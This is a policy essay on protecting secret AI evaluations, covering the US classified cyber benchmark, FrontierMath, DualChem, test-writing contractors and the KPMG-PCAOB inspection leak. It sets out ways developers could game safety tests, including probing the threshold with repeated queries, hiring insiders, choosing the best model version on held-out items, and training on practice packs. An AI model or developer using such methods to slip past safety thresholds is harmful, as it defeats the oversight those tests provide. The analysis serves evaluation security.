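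The order describes the benchmark as classified but also permits sharing. The agencies are to develop it while "sharing such assessments with AI developers and researchers as appropriate". It isn't clear what "such assessments" covers. It could mean only a model's results, but Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) took it to include the threshold. It also isn't clear who decides what to share. The order gives "such a determination" to the NSA's director. That phrase most naturally refers to the threshold, but Senator Ted Budd (2026), in a letter to the White House, read it as the decision to share. The order has no criteria for when sharing is appropriate.

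The order also has no rule about where people who write the test may work next. It covers only cyber capabilities, so section 3 doesn't protect a secret test of whether a model can help someone make a biological weapon, although an agency could classify such a test separately.

A developer could learn about the threshold without an insider by asking whether its models are covered. Suppose it has its own cyber test and thinks the government's threshold lies somewhere between 40 and 80 points on it. It asks about a version that scores 60. If that version is covered, the threshold is probably between 40 and 60. Three such answers would narrow the range from 40 points to 5, though the estimate would be rougher than that because the two tests won't rank models identically. Axios reported that officials have encouraged companies to submit models close to release instead of early versions, which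 gives developers fewer chances to ask.

Developers have a reason to want this information. According to Protect Democracy's *Complaint* (2026), a Commerce Department directive on June 12 led to the worldwide suspension of two Anthropic models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, within ninety minutes. The department lifted its controls on June 30. The directive relied on export-control powers, not the new benchmark, but it showed developers what can happen once the government considers a model dangerous. A developer can avoid review by declining to take part, which makes cheating less necessary, but it could still prefer an official finding that its model is below the threshold.

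### From background check to lifelong duty

A separate order, Executive Order 13526, sets the general conditions for seeing classified information. The government must have found a person eligible, and that person must have signed a nondisclosure agreement and need the particular information for their work.

The clearance process starts with a long questionnaire about the applicant's past addresses, jobs, foreign contacts, debts, drug use and criminal record. Investigators check the answers and, for higher clearances, interview people who know the applicant. Officials then judge the results against thirteen national guidelines, and automated checks of criminal and financial records continue afterwards.

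Clearance investigators look for people who might be disloyal, careless or easy to blackmail. Someone who is none of these but hopes to work at OpenAI in two years should pass easily. The check is more useful against second jobs, because one of the guidelines covers outside work that conflicts with a person's security duties. Investigators could therefore object to a test writer who also does paid work for a developer.

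A clearance doesn't entitle its holder to see everything at that level. Under the "need-to-know" rule, whoever holds a document has to decide that the next reader needs it for an official task. The rule makes compartmentalization a legal requirement, but it limits how much can leak only if the agencies divide up the test. Several agencies share the work on the benchmark, and Axios reported that various officials, not a single office, will review models, so many people may have a legitimate need to know the threshold.

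Everyone with access signs Standard Form 312, the government's nondisclosure agreement for classified information. It covers conversations and unmarked information as well as marked documents. Signers who are unsure whether something is classified must ask an authorised official before disclosing it. They also agree to hand over to the government any payment they receive for an unauthorised disclosure. These duties last for life, even after signers leave, unless the government releases them in writing.

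The form permits whistleblowing through official channels. A tester who thought the NSA had set the threshold too high could complain to an inspector general or to Congress, but could not give the classified details to a newspaper.

### Snepp and the criminal law

Some agencies, including the NSA and the CIA, also require current and former staff to submit writing about their work for pre-publication review. Standard Form 312 doesn't impose this requirement by itself, and it is not public whether the requirement covers everyone working on the benchmark.

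The Supreme Court strongly backed the duty in *Snepp v. United States* (1980). Frank Snepp, a former CIA officer, published a book about the fall of Saigon without submitting it for review, although he had agreed in writing to do so. For the purposes of the case, the government conceded that the book contained nothing classified. The Court still ruled for the government, 6–3 and without oral argument, and made Snepp give up all the profits. The three dissenters objected that the remedy had no basis in statute, the contract or the common law.

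*Snepp* matters here because leaks of test content are hard to prove. The government only had to show that Snepp had skipped the review, not that he had revealed a secret. The majority also preferred taking his profits over holding a jury trial for damages, partly because the government might have to reveal more secrets to win at trial.

But the rule is about publication. It would apply to a former tester who wrote an article on how the NSA measures hacking skill, and the NSA also reviews résumés. A tester who joins a developer and gives advice in a meeting has nothing to submit for review, and a developer that benefited from a leak would have a strong reason not to publish what it learned.

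Leaking can also be a crime, though no single US law punishes every disclosure of classified information. The main statute, section 793 of title 18, is part of the Espionage Act and carries up to ten years in prison for wilfully giving national defence information to someone not entitled to receive it. The maximum under the Trade Secrets Act is one year.

A prosecution over a remembered test item could still fail. If the defendant leaked information rather than a document, prosecutors have to show that the defendant had reason to believe it could injure the United States or help a foreign country. A tester who helped an American developer might deny both. Prosecutors could answer that the threshold exists to catch models that might be used to attack American networks, so helping a model stay below it injures the country. That argument seems reasonable if the tester leaked the threshold or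 a live test item, but weak if the tester leaked only that the graders prefer short answers.

Prosecutors would also have to discuss the test in court without revealing it. The Classified Information Procedures Act lets a judge approve summaries or substitutes for secret evidence, as long as the defendant can still mount a proper defence. If neither would allow that, the government might drop the case to protect the test.

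### When a cleared tester joins a developer

A cleared tester who leaves the job returns any classified material, attends a debriefing and signs an acknowledgement that their secrecy duties continue. Their access ends at once, but another employer doing classified work can usually have the clearance reactivated within about two years without a full new investigation.

The clearance requirement is meant to protect the test, but it also makes testers slightly more attractive to hire. A developer that sells its models to defence or intelligence agencies needs cleared staff. New clearances can take many months, and a company can't simply buy one for an employee. A former NSA tester would bring both a clearance and knowledge of AI.

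Even if the tester's new manager has the same level of clearance and the two meet in a room approved for classified conversation, the tester can't tell the manager which attacks are on the test, because the manager has no official need to know. If the NSA has decided to share an assessment with the manager, the tester and manager may discuss what the NSA has authorised the manager to receive, but not the rest of the test.

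That line would be hard to keep in daily work. Two colleagues who hold clearances and know the model's result could easily move from discussing the result to discussing the reason for it. If the NSA later suspected a leak, the developer could say, perhaps truthfully, that its information came from an authorised briefing. Records of exactly what the NSA shared, and with whom, would help settle such a dispute. The developer could also keep the people who receive classified assessments away from the teams that train its models, but nothing in section 3 requires that.

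One advantage of cleared staff is that they have been trained to handle secrets and know whom to ask when they are unsure. At a contractor that does no classified work, a former tester may be the only person in the office who knows that the rules exist.

Classification works best for things that people can mark, lock up and count. The government can keep test items on a separate network, log everyone who opens them and search bags at the door. A paraphrase of classified information is also classified, so rewriting a test item doesn't remove its protection. Classification also improves on an ordinary NDA because the government can classify a list of individually public facts if the combination reveals something new. A test blueprint can therefore be classified even if textbooks cover every topic in it.

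A tester's judgment about what a test rewards is much harder to protect. Someone who has spent two years on the benchmark might notice that models usually fail when they have to recover from a mistake halfway through a long attack. If they later work for a developer, they might recommend more training on recovering from mistakes. This is good advice for almost any AI agent, and many people who have never seen the benchmark would give it. If the benchmark rewards recovery, the developer has gained something from the secret test, but an investigator would have no document to trace and probably no statement to call classified.

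A clearance also doesn't guarantee that someone will stay trustworthy. At a US nuclear site, cleared insiders gave away details of a security exercise, so guards knew in advance how it would go.

### The government's reasons for secrecy

Secrecy keeps developers from training on the test items, and in cyber tests it also keeps useful information from criminals. A detailed report on which attacks a new model can carry out could help them choose a model and a target before anyone has repaired the weaknesses. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, summarising the Wall Street Journal, linked the tighter control of test reports to officials' growing concern that models such as Mythos could assist with cyberattacks or biological weapons.

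There is also a case for hiding who gets early access. Responding to Protect Democracy, a nonprofit that sued for records about the framework, the government argued that trusted partners' names come from confidential customer lists it received for national security purposes. A public list could also show hackers where to look for a powerful model that isn't yet on sale. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns that federal systems holding sensitive model details could also become targets.

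The government's reasons for withholding the framework's text are less convincing. Officials have cited national security and said the document is still changing, according to the Daily Signal's *Trump Admin Considering Expanding AI Framework to Open Models* (2026). In the same article, Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a think tank, accepted that there may be good reasons to classify the benchmark but saw "no good reason to hide how the program works". That seems right as a general rule, because knowing how long the government may keep a model doesn't help developers train it to pass a test. Passages that describe how a particular agency stores models could be exceptions.

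### What the secrecy costs

The first drawback was less public reporting. In June 2026 officials told CAISI, as the US centre was then called, to pause its public reports on models while agencies carried out the order. Gizmodo, citing the Journal, reported that the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, was among those who gave the instruction. The centre could still test models and share the results within the government.

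Senator Budd objected on June 26. Budd supported the NSA's role and agreed that the security risks were serious, but asked that CAISI be free to publish its research "to the extent possible". Budd's example, CAISI's work on DeepSeek, is a good one, because the report on DeepSeek V4 Pro, published on May 1, gave the model's score on the unreleased PortBench without revealing the test. An agency can often publish results while keeping the test items secret. A precise score on the classified benchmark might reveal too much about the threshold, but that hardly justifies withholding every report on every model.

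Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports that in May the Commerce Department removed the part of its website describing CAISI's testing agreements with xAI, Google and Microsoft. The department gave no explanation.

The framework itself was ready by the August 1 deadline. The order does not classify it, but an official told Axios that this "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast" such things to everyone. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had already commented on a draft. On August 4 the White House went through the final version with selected companies, and those not invited were not told what it contained, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026).

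Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, reports that smaller and open-source developers were largely excluded. More than 25 organisations from the left and right asked the White House to publish the framework, arguing that secrecy entrenches the biggest developers. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), which helped lead the effort, wrote that the framework "must be public".

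The White House's choice of whom to invite is partly defensible, because many of the uninvited firms have nothing to submit yet. The framework excludes open models, whose weights anyone can download, and will probably leave out companies with less advanced systems. But a firm that is catching up needs to know when its next model will be covered, and Semafor reported a worry in the industry that firms without a briefing won't volunteer for a review they know so little about. Even the invited companies have little information. Axios reported in September that they couldn't scan or photograph the final document, and one source summed up its definition of a covered model as "you know what I mean".

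Protect Democracy requested the framework and related records on August 7 under the Freedom of Information Act, which gives the public a right to federal records unless an exemption applies. It sued on September 1 for the framework's text, the terms of participation, the names of participants and the legal basis. Its complaint expressly excludes the classified benchmark and the thresholds. The government sent 132 pages in September. In *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, Marcus (2026) considered this only a very partial disclosure.

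On October 30 the government refused to release the rest. According to Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026), it withheld 30 records totaling 60 pages and said it could not release any part of them separately. The records are 28 messages to AI companies about trusted partners, a draft executive order, and the framework itself, a seven-page document dated July 31. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported that the government refused despite a September agreement with Protect Democracy.

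To withhold the framework, the government cited exemptions covering national security, a 2015 law on sharing cybersecurity information, and the protection of internal deliberations and legal advice. The national security exemption applies only to properly classified material, which seems to conflict with the official's remark in August. But agencies can classify a document after someone requests it, under stricter rules, so both positions may have been correct when the government took them. It is still surprising that the government could not release a single sentence of the framework, given how much of it companies had already heard. In the documents it reviewed, Bot Mutiny found no court ruling on the exemptions.

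A group of U.S. senators (2026) suggested a more sensible division between public and classified material in an August letter asking for a public framework. They wanted the administration to explain its current policy in an unclassified reply, with a classified annex if necessary. The same division would suit the framework, with the procedure published and the threshold and any sensitive security arrangements kept in the annex.

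Publishing the procedure would also make insiders less valuable to developers. Now, a developer that missed the August briefing can learn the rules most easily by hiring someone who was there or helped write them. That person may also know the threshold or some of the test items, so a company that only wanted to know how to submit a model could end up employing someone who knows how to pass.

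## Contractors who write AI tests: FrontierMath and DualChem

Writing an AI test rarely requires a security clearance. Many test writers are specialists who freelance for a company or research group for a few weeks, and some of those companies also sell training data to developers. Two tests written outside government show how a developer can have access to secret items, or ties to a company that wrote them, without hiring anyone from a public testing body. FrontierMath is a mathematics test by Epoch AI, which gave OpenAI most of the problems and solutions under a contract. DualChem is a chemistry test that Scale AI built with CAISSI, the US centre. Meta, which develops its own AI models, owns almost half of Scale, though no one has alleged that DualChem leaked.

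### OpenAI's access to FrontierMath

Epoch announced FrontierMath in November 2024 as a set of difficult, unpublished problems. On December 20, OpenAI announced that its o3 model had solved 25.2% of them, up from a previous best of 2.0%, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3*. The same day, Epoch released a new version of its paper thanking OpenAI for its support, which earlier versions had not mentioned.

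A January 2025 post on the forum LessWrong, *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, objected that many of the people who wrote the problems had not known about the funding. Epoch AI then published the terms of the deal in *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*. OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems and owned all of them. It had the statements and solutions for 250, and would get only the statements for the other 50, the "holdout" set. Epoch may test any company's model on the problems and publish the results, but it needs OpenAI's written permission to show the problems to anyone else.

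Epoch's staff had described the holdout set differently a few days earlier. Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch called it "unseen" by OpenAI. Elliot Glazer, Epoch's lead mathematician, said it was still in development and that Epoch had not yet verified o3's score. Glazer believed the score was genuine and that OpenAI had not trained on the problems, but said Epoch could not vouch for OpenAI until Epoch had run its own test. Epoch therefore had no finished holdout set for checking o3's 25.2% score when OpenAI published it.

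OpenAI's access to the 50 problem statements matters because a developer can pay mathematicians to solve the problems, or wait until it has a model that can, and then train other models on the answers. This kind of holdout set protects a test less as models improve.

Besiroglu said OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on the problems. Several readers urged Epoch to get the promise in writing. One contributing mathematician doubted that this would be very reassuring, since outsiders could not check whether OpenAI had kept its promise, and developers often train on test data without noticing. Those are good reasons not to rely on a written promise, but it would still be better than a verbal one, because Epoch would have a contract to enforce and an OpenAI employee who saw a violation would recognize it.

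### Using a test without training on it

The promise covered training, but a developer can also use a test to choose between versions of a model. The LessWrong post reported second-hand that OpenAI used the problems for validation, which usually means measuring a model's progress during development.

Suppose a developer has ten versions of a model, each able to solve 25% of problems like these, and tests all ten on the 250 problems for which it has solutions. The scores will differ by chance, with a standard deviation of about 2.7 points. If the versions' scores vary independently, the best of the ten will average about 29%. A developer that keeps this version and publishes its score will overstate the model's ability by about 4 points, even though no problem has entered the training data.

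Repeated testing can also make the model more capable, because the developer learns which training methods work. Some readers of the post objected to this more than to inflated scores. They thought that contributors who wanted to help the world notice dangerous capabilities had instead helped OpenAI build them.

The holdout set can reveal only large score inflation. If the true success rate is near 25% and the problems are equally difficult, a model's scores on the 250 problems and the 50 holdout problems would have to differ by about 13 percentage points before chance became an unlikely explanation. The 4-point gain in the example would go unnoticed. To catch small leaks, a testing body would need a much larger holdout set or combined results from several rounds.

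### What the mathematicians knew

More than 60 mathematicians wrote problems for FrontierMath. They signed nondisclosure agreements and were told not to email about the problems or work on them in the online tools Overleaf or Colab. According to the LessWrong post, most contributors seem to have believed that the questions and answers would stay private and that only Epoch would run the test.

Epoch told some contributors, but not all, that an AI company was paying, and it did not name OpenAI. Besiroglu said the contract had prevented Epoch from disclosing the funder's identity or its access to the data. Epoch later described the restriction more narrowly, saying it had needed permission to name OpenAI publicly but could have told every contributor that an AI company was the sponsor.

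There is no sign that any mathematician broke the agreement. The Decoder reported that the agreement only required contributors to keep the problems confidential and did not limit what Epoch could do with them. Epoch could therefore deliver 250 problems with solutions to a company whose models the test would measure, even though a contributor could not email one problem to a colleague. A testing body that buys test items needs to establish who will own them before it asks writers to sign anything.

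Epoch promised that in future work it would tell contributors about industry funding and data access before they took part, and that it would publish such arrangements itself. It also began contacting the FrontierMath contributors individually. These changes let mathematicians decide whether to take part knowing who funds the work and who can see the data, but they do not stop a developer from buying access. OpenAI had already commissioned a further set of harder problems. An Epoch employee guessed that a separate test of computer use would stay entirely private, but declined to commit Epoch to that.

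A compromised mathematics test does limited damage, because an inflated score misleads customers and forecasters but does not get a dangerous model past a safety limit. DualChem is closer to the tests that governments want to keep secret.

### What Scale published about DualChem

DualChem is the first test from a research agreement that Scale signed with the US centre in February 2025. Scale released the results on October 28, 2026. The government chose chemistry as the subject, and CAISSI and other federal experts helped set the scope and question categories. Chemists, most with advanced degrees, developed 600 questions, and reviewers with doctorates checked them. The questions are "dual-use", meaning that the same answer could help a legitimate researcher or someone planning harm.

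Scale tested more than 30 models. *Introducing DualChem* (Sehwag, 2026) reports that they answered about 50% of the questions correctly on average, and that the best model answered about 67% correctly. People with bachelor's degrees in chemistry scored about 32% on dual-use tasks without a model's help and about 48% with it. The models often recognised that a question was dual-use but usually answered it anyway. The models' ratings of how dangerous a question was agreed only weakly with the experts' ratings.

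A developer might want a high or low accuracy score, depending on whether it is selling the model to chemists or trying to avoid restrictions. For the danger ratings, it would want to match the experts. An insider who remembered how the experts had rated different kinds of request could help it do this without remembering any particular question.

Scale has published the results, a research paper, and the main areas of chemistry the test covers, but the questions are supposed to be kept from developers. Max Fenkell, Scale's head of policy, told FedScoop that models "overfit" to widely distributed tests, meaning that they learn the tests instead of the subject. In FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026), he says it was essential that models had never seen the material and that "the data is held out".

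Fenkell's statement does not specify who can read the questions. Writers, reviewers and the chemistry graduates in Scale's experiment have presumably seen some of them. If Scale tested closed models in the usual way, it also sent the questions to the developers' servers. Neither the announcement nor Fenkell's interview describes any guarantee that developers did not record the questions.

A leak by one writer would probably have a small effect. A writer who wrote 40 of the 600 questions could leak only those 40. If a developer trained a model with a true score of 50% to answer 95% of them correctly, its overall score would rise only to 53%. A leak from Scale's central files could expose all 600 questions. Limiting each writer to their own questions therefore gives CAISSI little protection unless Scale also restricts who can open the complete set.

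US law offers some protection against leaks from CAISSI's side. The Trade Secrets Act may cover DualChem's questions, because a private company's chemists wrote them. Federal law also lets agencies withhold commercially valuable results of such research agreements from the public for up to five years. But neither rule controls what Scale does with its own copy.

### Scale's ties to Meta

In June 2025, four months after Scale signed its agreement with the US centre, Meta bought 49% of the company. The deal valued Scale at more than $29 billion, according to *AI 数据公司凶猛* (2026), an article by the Chinese business site Huxiu (虎嗅网). Alexandr Wang, Scale's founder and chief executive, left to work for Meta and is now its AI chief. He kept a seat on Scale's board when he left. Scale released DualChem 16 months later, so many of the test's questions may not have existed at the time of the deal.

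Reuters reported that month that Google, Scale's largest customer, planned to stop working with it. Companies competing with Meta feared that their orders for training data would reveal what they were researching. OpenAI was also ending its work with Scale, but had started doing so before the deal. A Scale spokesperson said the company was committed to protecting customer data.

Google and the US centre both give Scale information that would interest Meta. Google could take its work elsewhere, at some expense, but the centre has far less money and may find it harder to replace a partner that can recruit hundreds of chemists.

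In *Training Data Is a National Security Asset* (Fenkell, 2026), Scale argues that data of this kind is sensitive. The company says it does not sell data to Chinese developers, and has turned down revenue as a result, because data used "to train and test" leading models contains the expertise of the people who created it and reflects the priorities of the developers that commissioned it. If that reasoning is sound, it also raises the question of what prevents a Scale shareholder in California from getting access to DualChem.

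The DualChem announcement does not mention Meta, and the two barriers that Scale describes, holding out the data and refusing Chinese customers, leave that question open. Scale may well have better internal protections. It has a strong commercial reason to, because a leak could end its growing work for governments. Two weeks after DualChem, it released a test of legal reasoning under Singapore's law, with 1,860 scenarios (Sehwag, 2026, *Scale and Singapore's IMDA Advance AI Evaluation with New Legal Reasoning Benchmark*). Fenkell told FedScoop that Scale could easily build such tests "over and over again" in whatever subjects the US government wanted.

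If governments accept offers like that, one company could end up holding many of their tests. CAISSI could reasonably ask Scale for a list of everyone with access to DualChem, a log of who opens it, and a written assurance that nobody on the list does work for Meta.

### One market for tests and training data

A firewall inside Scale would not stop its freelancers from working for other companies, and large companies now recruit specialists to write both test items and training tasks. Mercor, which started in 2023 by matching engineers with employers, sells training data and also evaluates models. It had revenue of $614 million in the first half of 2026, about 91% of it from AI developers, according to 茄子 (2026), in *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年*, a Chinese summary of reporting by The Information. Its customers include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Mercor says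 about 30,000 professionals work on its platform each week.

Tests and training tasks appear to pay writers about the same. A reader of the LessWrong post cited job advertisements in which Epoch offered $300 to $1,000 per mathematics problem. Barber and Denain heard that developers pay $200 to $2,000 for a training task, but the company that supplies the task keeps part of that. Mercor pays contractors about two-thirds of its revenue. If other suppliers do the same, a writer would receive roughly $130 to $1,300. Much more training work is available, so a mathematician who enjoys writing problems will probably do both.

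虎嗅网's *大模型数据的隐秘江湖* (2026), an article on the hidden side of the data trade, reports that some Chinese data companies create benchmarks and then deliberately sell developers practice packs from the same source. They also reportedly rework test questions to help developers raise their scores. An earlier 虎嗅网 article on the industry mentions reports of buying questions to climb leaderboards.

These accounts rely heavily on unnamed people in the industry, and they concern leaderboards, not secret government tests. They are still the most direct evidence that a test maker's knowledge can be bought. Experiments by Spiesberger and colleagues suggest that a practice pack from the same source may be enough to raise a model's score, even if it contains no exact copies of the test questions.

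The six largest Chinese developers also spend about $500 million a year with American data-labelling companies, according to a Forbes estimate cited in EconoTimes' *Reports Link U.S. Data Vendors to Chinese AI Lab Training* (2026). Mercor plans to open an office in Asia and is seeking Chinese developers as clients, according to The Information's *Mercor Plans Asia Expansion as Demand for AI Training Data Grows*. Founders of Scale and Micro1, another data company, have criticised Mercor for selling to Chinese clients. Куликова's *Миллиардеры ИИ-рынка поссорились из-за Mercor* (in Russian) reports that Mercor's chief executive denied helping anyone copy OpenAI's or Anthropic's models.

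Scale's refusal to sell to Chinese developers applies only to Scale. A chemist who wrote questions for DualChem could later take a commission through another platform, and the finished task could go to a developer that Scale would have turned away.

### The Mercor breach

A company that stores work for several developers is also a good target for hackers. In March 2026 attackers planted malicious code in LiteLLM, a free software library that many companies use. Mercor was among the victims. Nolan (2026), in *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI*, reported that the breach may have exposed sensitive data about the company and its users. 虎嗅网 reported that 4 terabytes of data leaked.

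Meta suspended its work with Mercor, and OpenAI and Anthropic opened investigations. *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (The Next Web, 2026) reports that the stolen material may have included details of how leading developers train their models. A class action followed on behalf of more than 40,000 people. None of this coverage mentions stolen government tests. But Mercor also evaluates models, so an attacker looking for its training data could have found test material too.

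No insider had to break a promise for this to happen. Neither a writer's NDA nor a cooling-off period can stop a thief. The company can limit the damage by keeping less material in one place and deleting it sooner.

Mercor's customers don't seem to have punished it much. Meta's suspension was still in force in July, but Mercor's revenue in June was running at $2 billion a year, or about $167 million a month, compared with a monthly average of $102 million over the first half of the year. By July the company was in talks that would double its valuation to $20 billion (Dina, 2026, *Mercor eyes a $20bn valuation and buys Deeptune*). A testing body should not assume that fear of losing business will make such companies careful. It needs its own security requirements and a right to inspect in the contract.

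### Writers who work for both sides

Neither Epoch's account of FrontierMath nor Scale's announcement of DualChem mentions a rule against test writers also writing training tasks for a developer while they work on the test. Even an honest writer would find such a rule hard to follow, because data companies often hide who the customer is.

凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026), a Chinese-language article on people who train AI models, describes the experience of one Mercor contractor, who used the pseudonym Katya. Mercor required a contract, a background check and monitoring software on Katya's computer. Katya then joined several hundred people writing sample chatbot questions, ideal answers and detailed criteria for judging answers. Managers referred only to "the client" and did not explain what the project was for. The project ended within days. Mercor soon offered Katya another, and the induction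 meeting was 45 minutes after Katya signed the contract.

A contractor in that position can't tell a testing body whether they also work for OpenAI. They may not know whether they are writing a test or training material, since questions with ideal answers and marking criteria could be used for either. They would also struggle to compare a new contract with an old confidentiality agreement in 45 minutes.

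A lawsuit in California alleges that Mercor used software to monitor contractors' computers and shared the data with clients. It also alleges that Mercor trained clients' models on material that other companies may own. Mercor strongly disputes the claims, according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *USA AI startup Mercor sued over hiring practices and contractors data handling*. If the software works as the plaintiffs allege, a freelancer who opened a secret test item on a monitored computer could accidentally expose it to a developer.

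A testing body can prevent that accident by lending its writers a computer. Keeping them from doing any work for developers would cost more. Handshake AI, a competitor of Mercor, employs about 800 experts full time, according to 虎嗅网, so a testing body could also hire such people as staff and forbid outside work. With the US centre's budget, it could afford to hire only a few. It could ask its other writers to name the data companies they work through, even if they don't know the final customer, and give the most sensitive items to people who currently have no such work.

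## The audit inspectors who took secret inspection plans to KPMG

Unlike AI testing, auditing has a well-documented case of insiders leaking secrets, with records from a criminal trial and several official orders. Between 2015 and 2017, three employees of the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), the US regulator of auditors, gave confidential inspection plans to KPMG, one of the four largest accounting firms. Two of them went to work for KPMG, and the third was trying to get a job there.

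### Why KPMG wanted an inspector

Auditors check a company's accounts so that investors can rely on them. Congress created the PCAOB in 2002, after accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom, to check the auditors. Every year its inspectors choose a sample of each large firm's audits, read the workpapers (the auditors' record of what they checked and found) and question the auditors. If the auditors did too little work to support their conclusions, the inspectors report a deficiency.

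The PCAOB keeps secret which of a firm's audits it will inspect until it formally notifies the firm, and it never tells firms how it chooses. A firm that knew the selection early could put extra work into those audits and neglect the rest. AI testing bodies have the same reason to hide which test items they have drawn from a larger bank.

KPMG was doing badly in inspections. Inspectors found deficiencies in 34% of the KPMG audits they examined in 2012, and in 46% (23 of 50) in 2013. The figure for 2014 was 54%, according to *How Accountants Took Washington’s Revolving Door to a Criminal Extreme*, an investigation by the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group. The PCAOB's board rebuked KPMG's leaders at a meeting that December. Thomas Whittle, the KPMG partner who dealt with inspections, later called it "sort of a punch in the gut".

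KPMG responded partly by recruiting Brian Sweet, who worked on the PCAOB team that inspected it. *In the Matter of Cynthia Holder, CPA*, a 2018 order by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US securities markets, sets out the SEC's charges against five of the people involved. According to the order, KPMG's head of auditing called recruiting Sweet a "top priority". POGO reports that Sweet's pay rose from about $240,000 to $525,000.

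### What the inspectors passed on

Before leaving in April 2015, Sweet copied files from an internal PCAOB database to his office computer. On his last day he moved them to a personal hard drive, and he also took paper documents. The SEC's *In the Matter of KPMG LLP* (2019), whose facts KPMG admitted, describes what he had:

- the list of KPMG audits that the PCAOB planned to inspect in 2015
- the areas that inspectors would focus on in each audit
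- all the criteria the PCAOB used to choose KPMG audits
- inspection manuals and drafts of inspectors' comments

The list would be out of date within a year, like the timetable of an AI test. The selection criteria were more like a test blueprint, because they could also help KPMG predict later inspections.

At lunch on Sweet's first day, his new colleagues asked whether the PCAOB planned to inspect a particular client, and he hinted that it did. He testified that David Middendorf, who ran the national office's work on audit quality, told him the next day to remember where his paycheck came from, but Middendorf said at trial that he had told Sweet to share only what he was allowed to. Within days Whittle asked for the list and Sweet handed it over. The PCAOB had told KPMG about fewer than half of the inspections on it.

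Cynthia Holder, a friend of Sweet's, was still a PCAOB inspector and wanted to join him at KPMG. Eight days after Sweet started there, he asked her for a confidential document he had written at the PCAOB, and she sent it. POGO reports that she sent it from a personal email account, with the subject line "Anonymous Email" and a smiley face as the message. In June she told him that the PCAOB had cancelled an inspection of a KPMG client. She joined KPMG in August.

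Sweet also testified that Holder called him while she was inspecting a KPMG audit to ask whether she should report a possible problem. He said he advised against it and she agreed. If that is true, Holder let the firm influence an inspection result, which is worse than leaking a plan. A tester hoping for a job at a developer could similarly give its model the benefit of the doubt when grading an answer, without revealing any test content.

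With Sweet and Holder gone from the PCAOB, KPMG needed a source who still worked there. Jeffrey Wada, another inspector, had stayed friends with Holder. In March 2016 he learned he had not been promoted and complained angrily to a colleague. On March 28 he phoned Holder and read her the names of 13 KPMG clients that the PCAOB planned to inspect.

Wada's later leaks were more openly part of a job search. In January 2017 he gave Holder a preliminary list for that year, and around the same time he sent her his résumé and wrote, "I am now trying to sell myself to KPMG". In February he texted her, "Okay, I have the grocery list", and then read her 47 stock-market symbols over the phone, so he didn't have to take a file out of the building.

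### How KPMG used the plans

The 2015 list arrived too late to do much damage. KPMG had already locked the workpapers for all but two of the audits on it, so staff could not normally edit them. Sweet could still tell the partners in charge of those audits why the PCAOB had chosen them, which helped them prepare answers for the inspectors. In its training materials, KPMG stressed the importance of giving the "best first answer".

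In 2016 the timing was much better for KPMG. It had issued its opinions on the audits Wada named, but it was still within the 45 days that auditing standards allowed after each opinion for assembling the final file. Auditors are supposed to finish the audit before they issue the opinion, so the remaining work should be largely clerical. KPMG's leaders instead used the time to look for anything the inspectors might criticise.

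They concentrated on seven banks in a programme to improve KPMG's audits of loan-loss allowances, the money a bank sets aside for loans it expects to go bad. Inspectors had often criticised this part of KPMG's work. Sweet, Holder and other national office staff reviewed the workpapers and suggested changes, and the audit teams decided which to make. To hide the reason for the reviews, David Britt, a partner who helped lead the banking group, told colleagues that the office was gathering information on all 35 banks in the programme. Sweet testified that Whittle wanted to keep the real reason within "a circle of trust".

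Some of this work may have improved the audits. According to Sweet, one review found problems so serious that KPMG changed its conclusion about the audit. But investors in the other companies KPMG audited did not benefit from these extra reviews, and the PCAOB relied on the sample to judge the firm's ordinary work.

An AI developer would have a similar opportunity if it learned which test items were coming while it could still retrain the model. A testing body can reduce that risk by collecting the final version of the model before selecting the items, and by checking that this is the version it tests. KPMG later made a comparable change and now locks its electronic workpapers within two business days of issuing an audit opinion.

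KPMG also shared PCAOB secrets with an outside consultant it had hired in April 2015 to predict which audits the PCAOB would inspect in 2016. Sweet said that Middendorf and Whittle told him to share everything he knew, and he gave the consultant the selection criteria, first through a colleague and then directly. The SEC's order doesn't accuse the consultant of passing them on. But once a contractor has built confidential criteria into a forecasting model, it may be hard to remove them or to tell which later forecasts depend on them.

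Sweet's files also contained secrets about other firms. In April 2016 he sent a KPMG partner the PCAOB's comments on a rival's audit of a Spanish bank, because the partner was trying to win another Spanish bank as a client.

### Better results, and how the scheme came out

KPMG's inspection results improved substantially in 2016. Inspectors had no comments on the general loan-loss allowance, which they had often criticised before. They classed two of the audits Sweet had reviewed as "positive quality events", meaning audits so good that the PCAOB wanted to find out why. Whittle worried that if the firm didn't get the list again, deficiencies would return and the firm would struggle to explain them.

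After learning of the leak, the PCAOB inspected KPMG's audits of ten other banks to replace those KPMG had known about. Six of the ten audits had deficiencies in their work on loan-loss allowances. This suggests that KPMG had not fixed the problem across its bank audits, but it does not measure precisely how much the leak helped, because ten audits is a small number and the replacement banks may have differed from the original ones. An AI testing body that suspects a leak can also test again with fresh items, if it has kept some in reserve that the suspected source never saw.

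The good results did not expose the scheme, because the PCAOB took KPMG's unusual improvement as a success. This was reasonable, since KPMG had a programme meant to improve its results. In September 2026, CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors’ PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good* questioned a more recent improvement at the four largest firms. Better preparation, easier inspections and leaks can all raise results, so an improvement alone doesn't show which one caused it.

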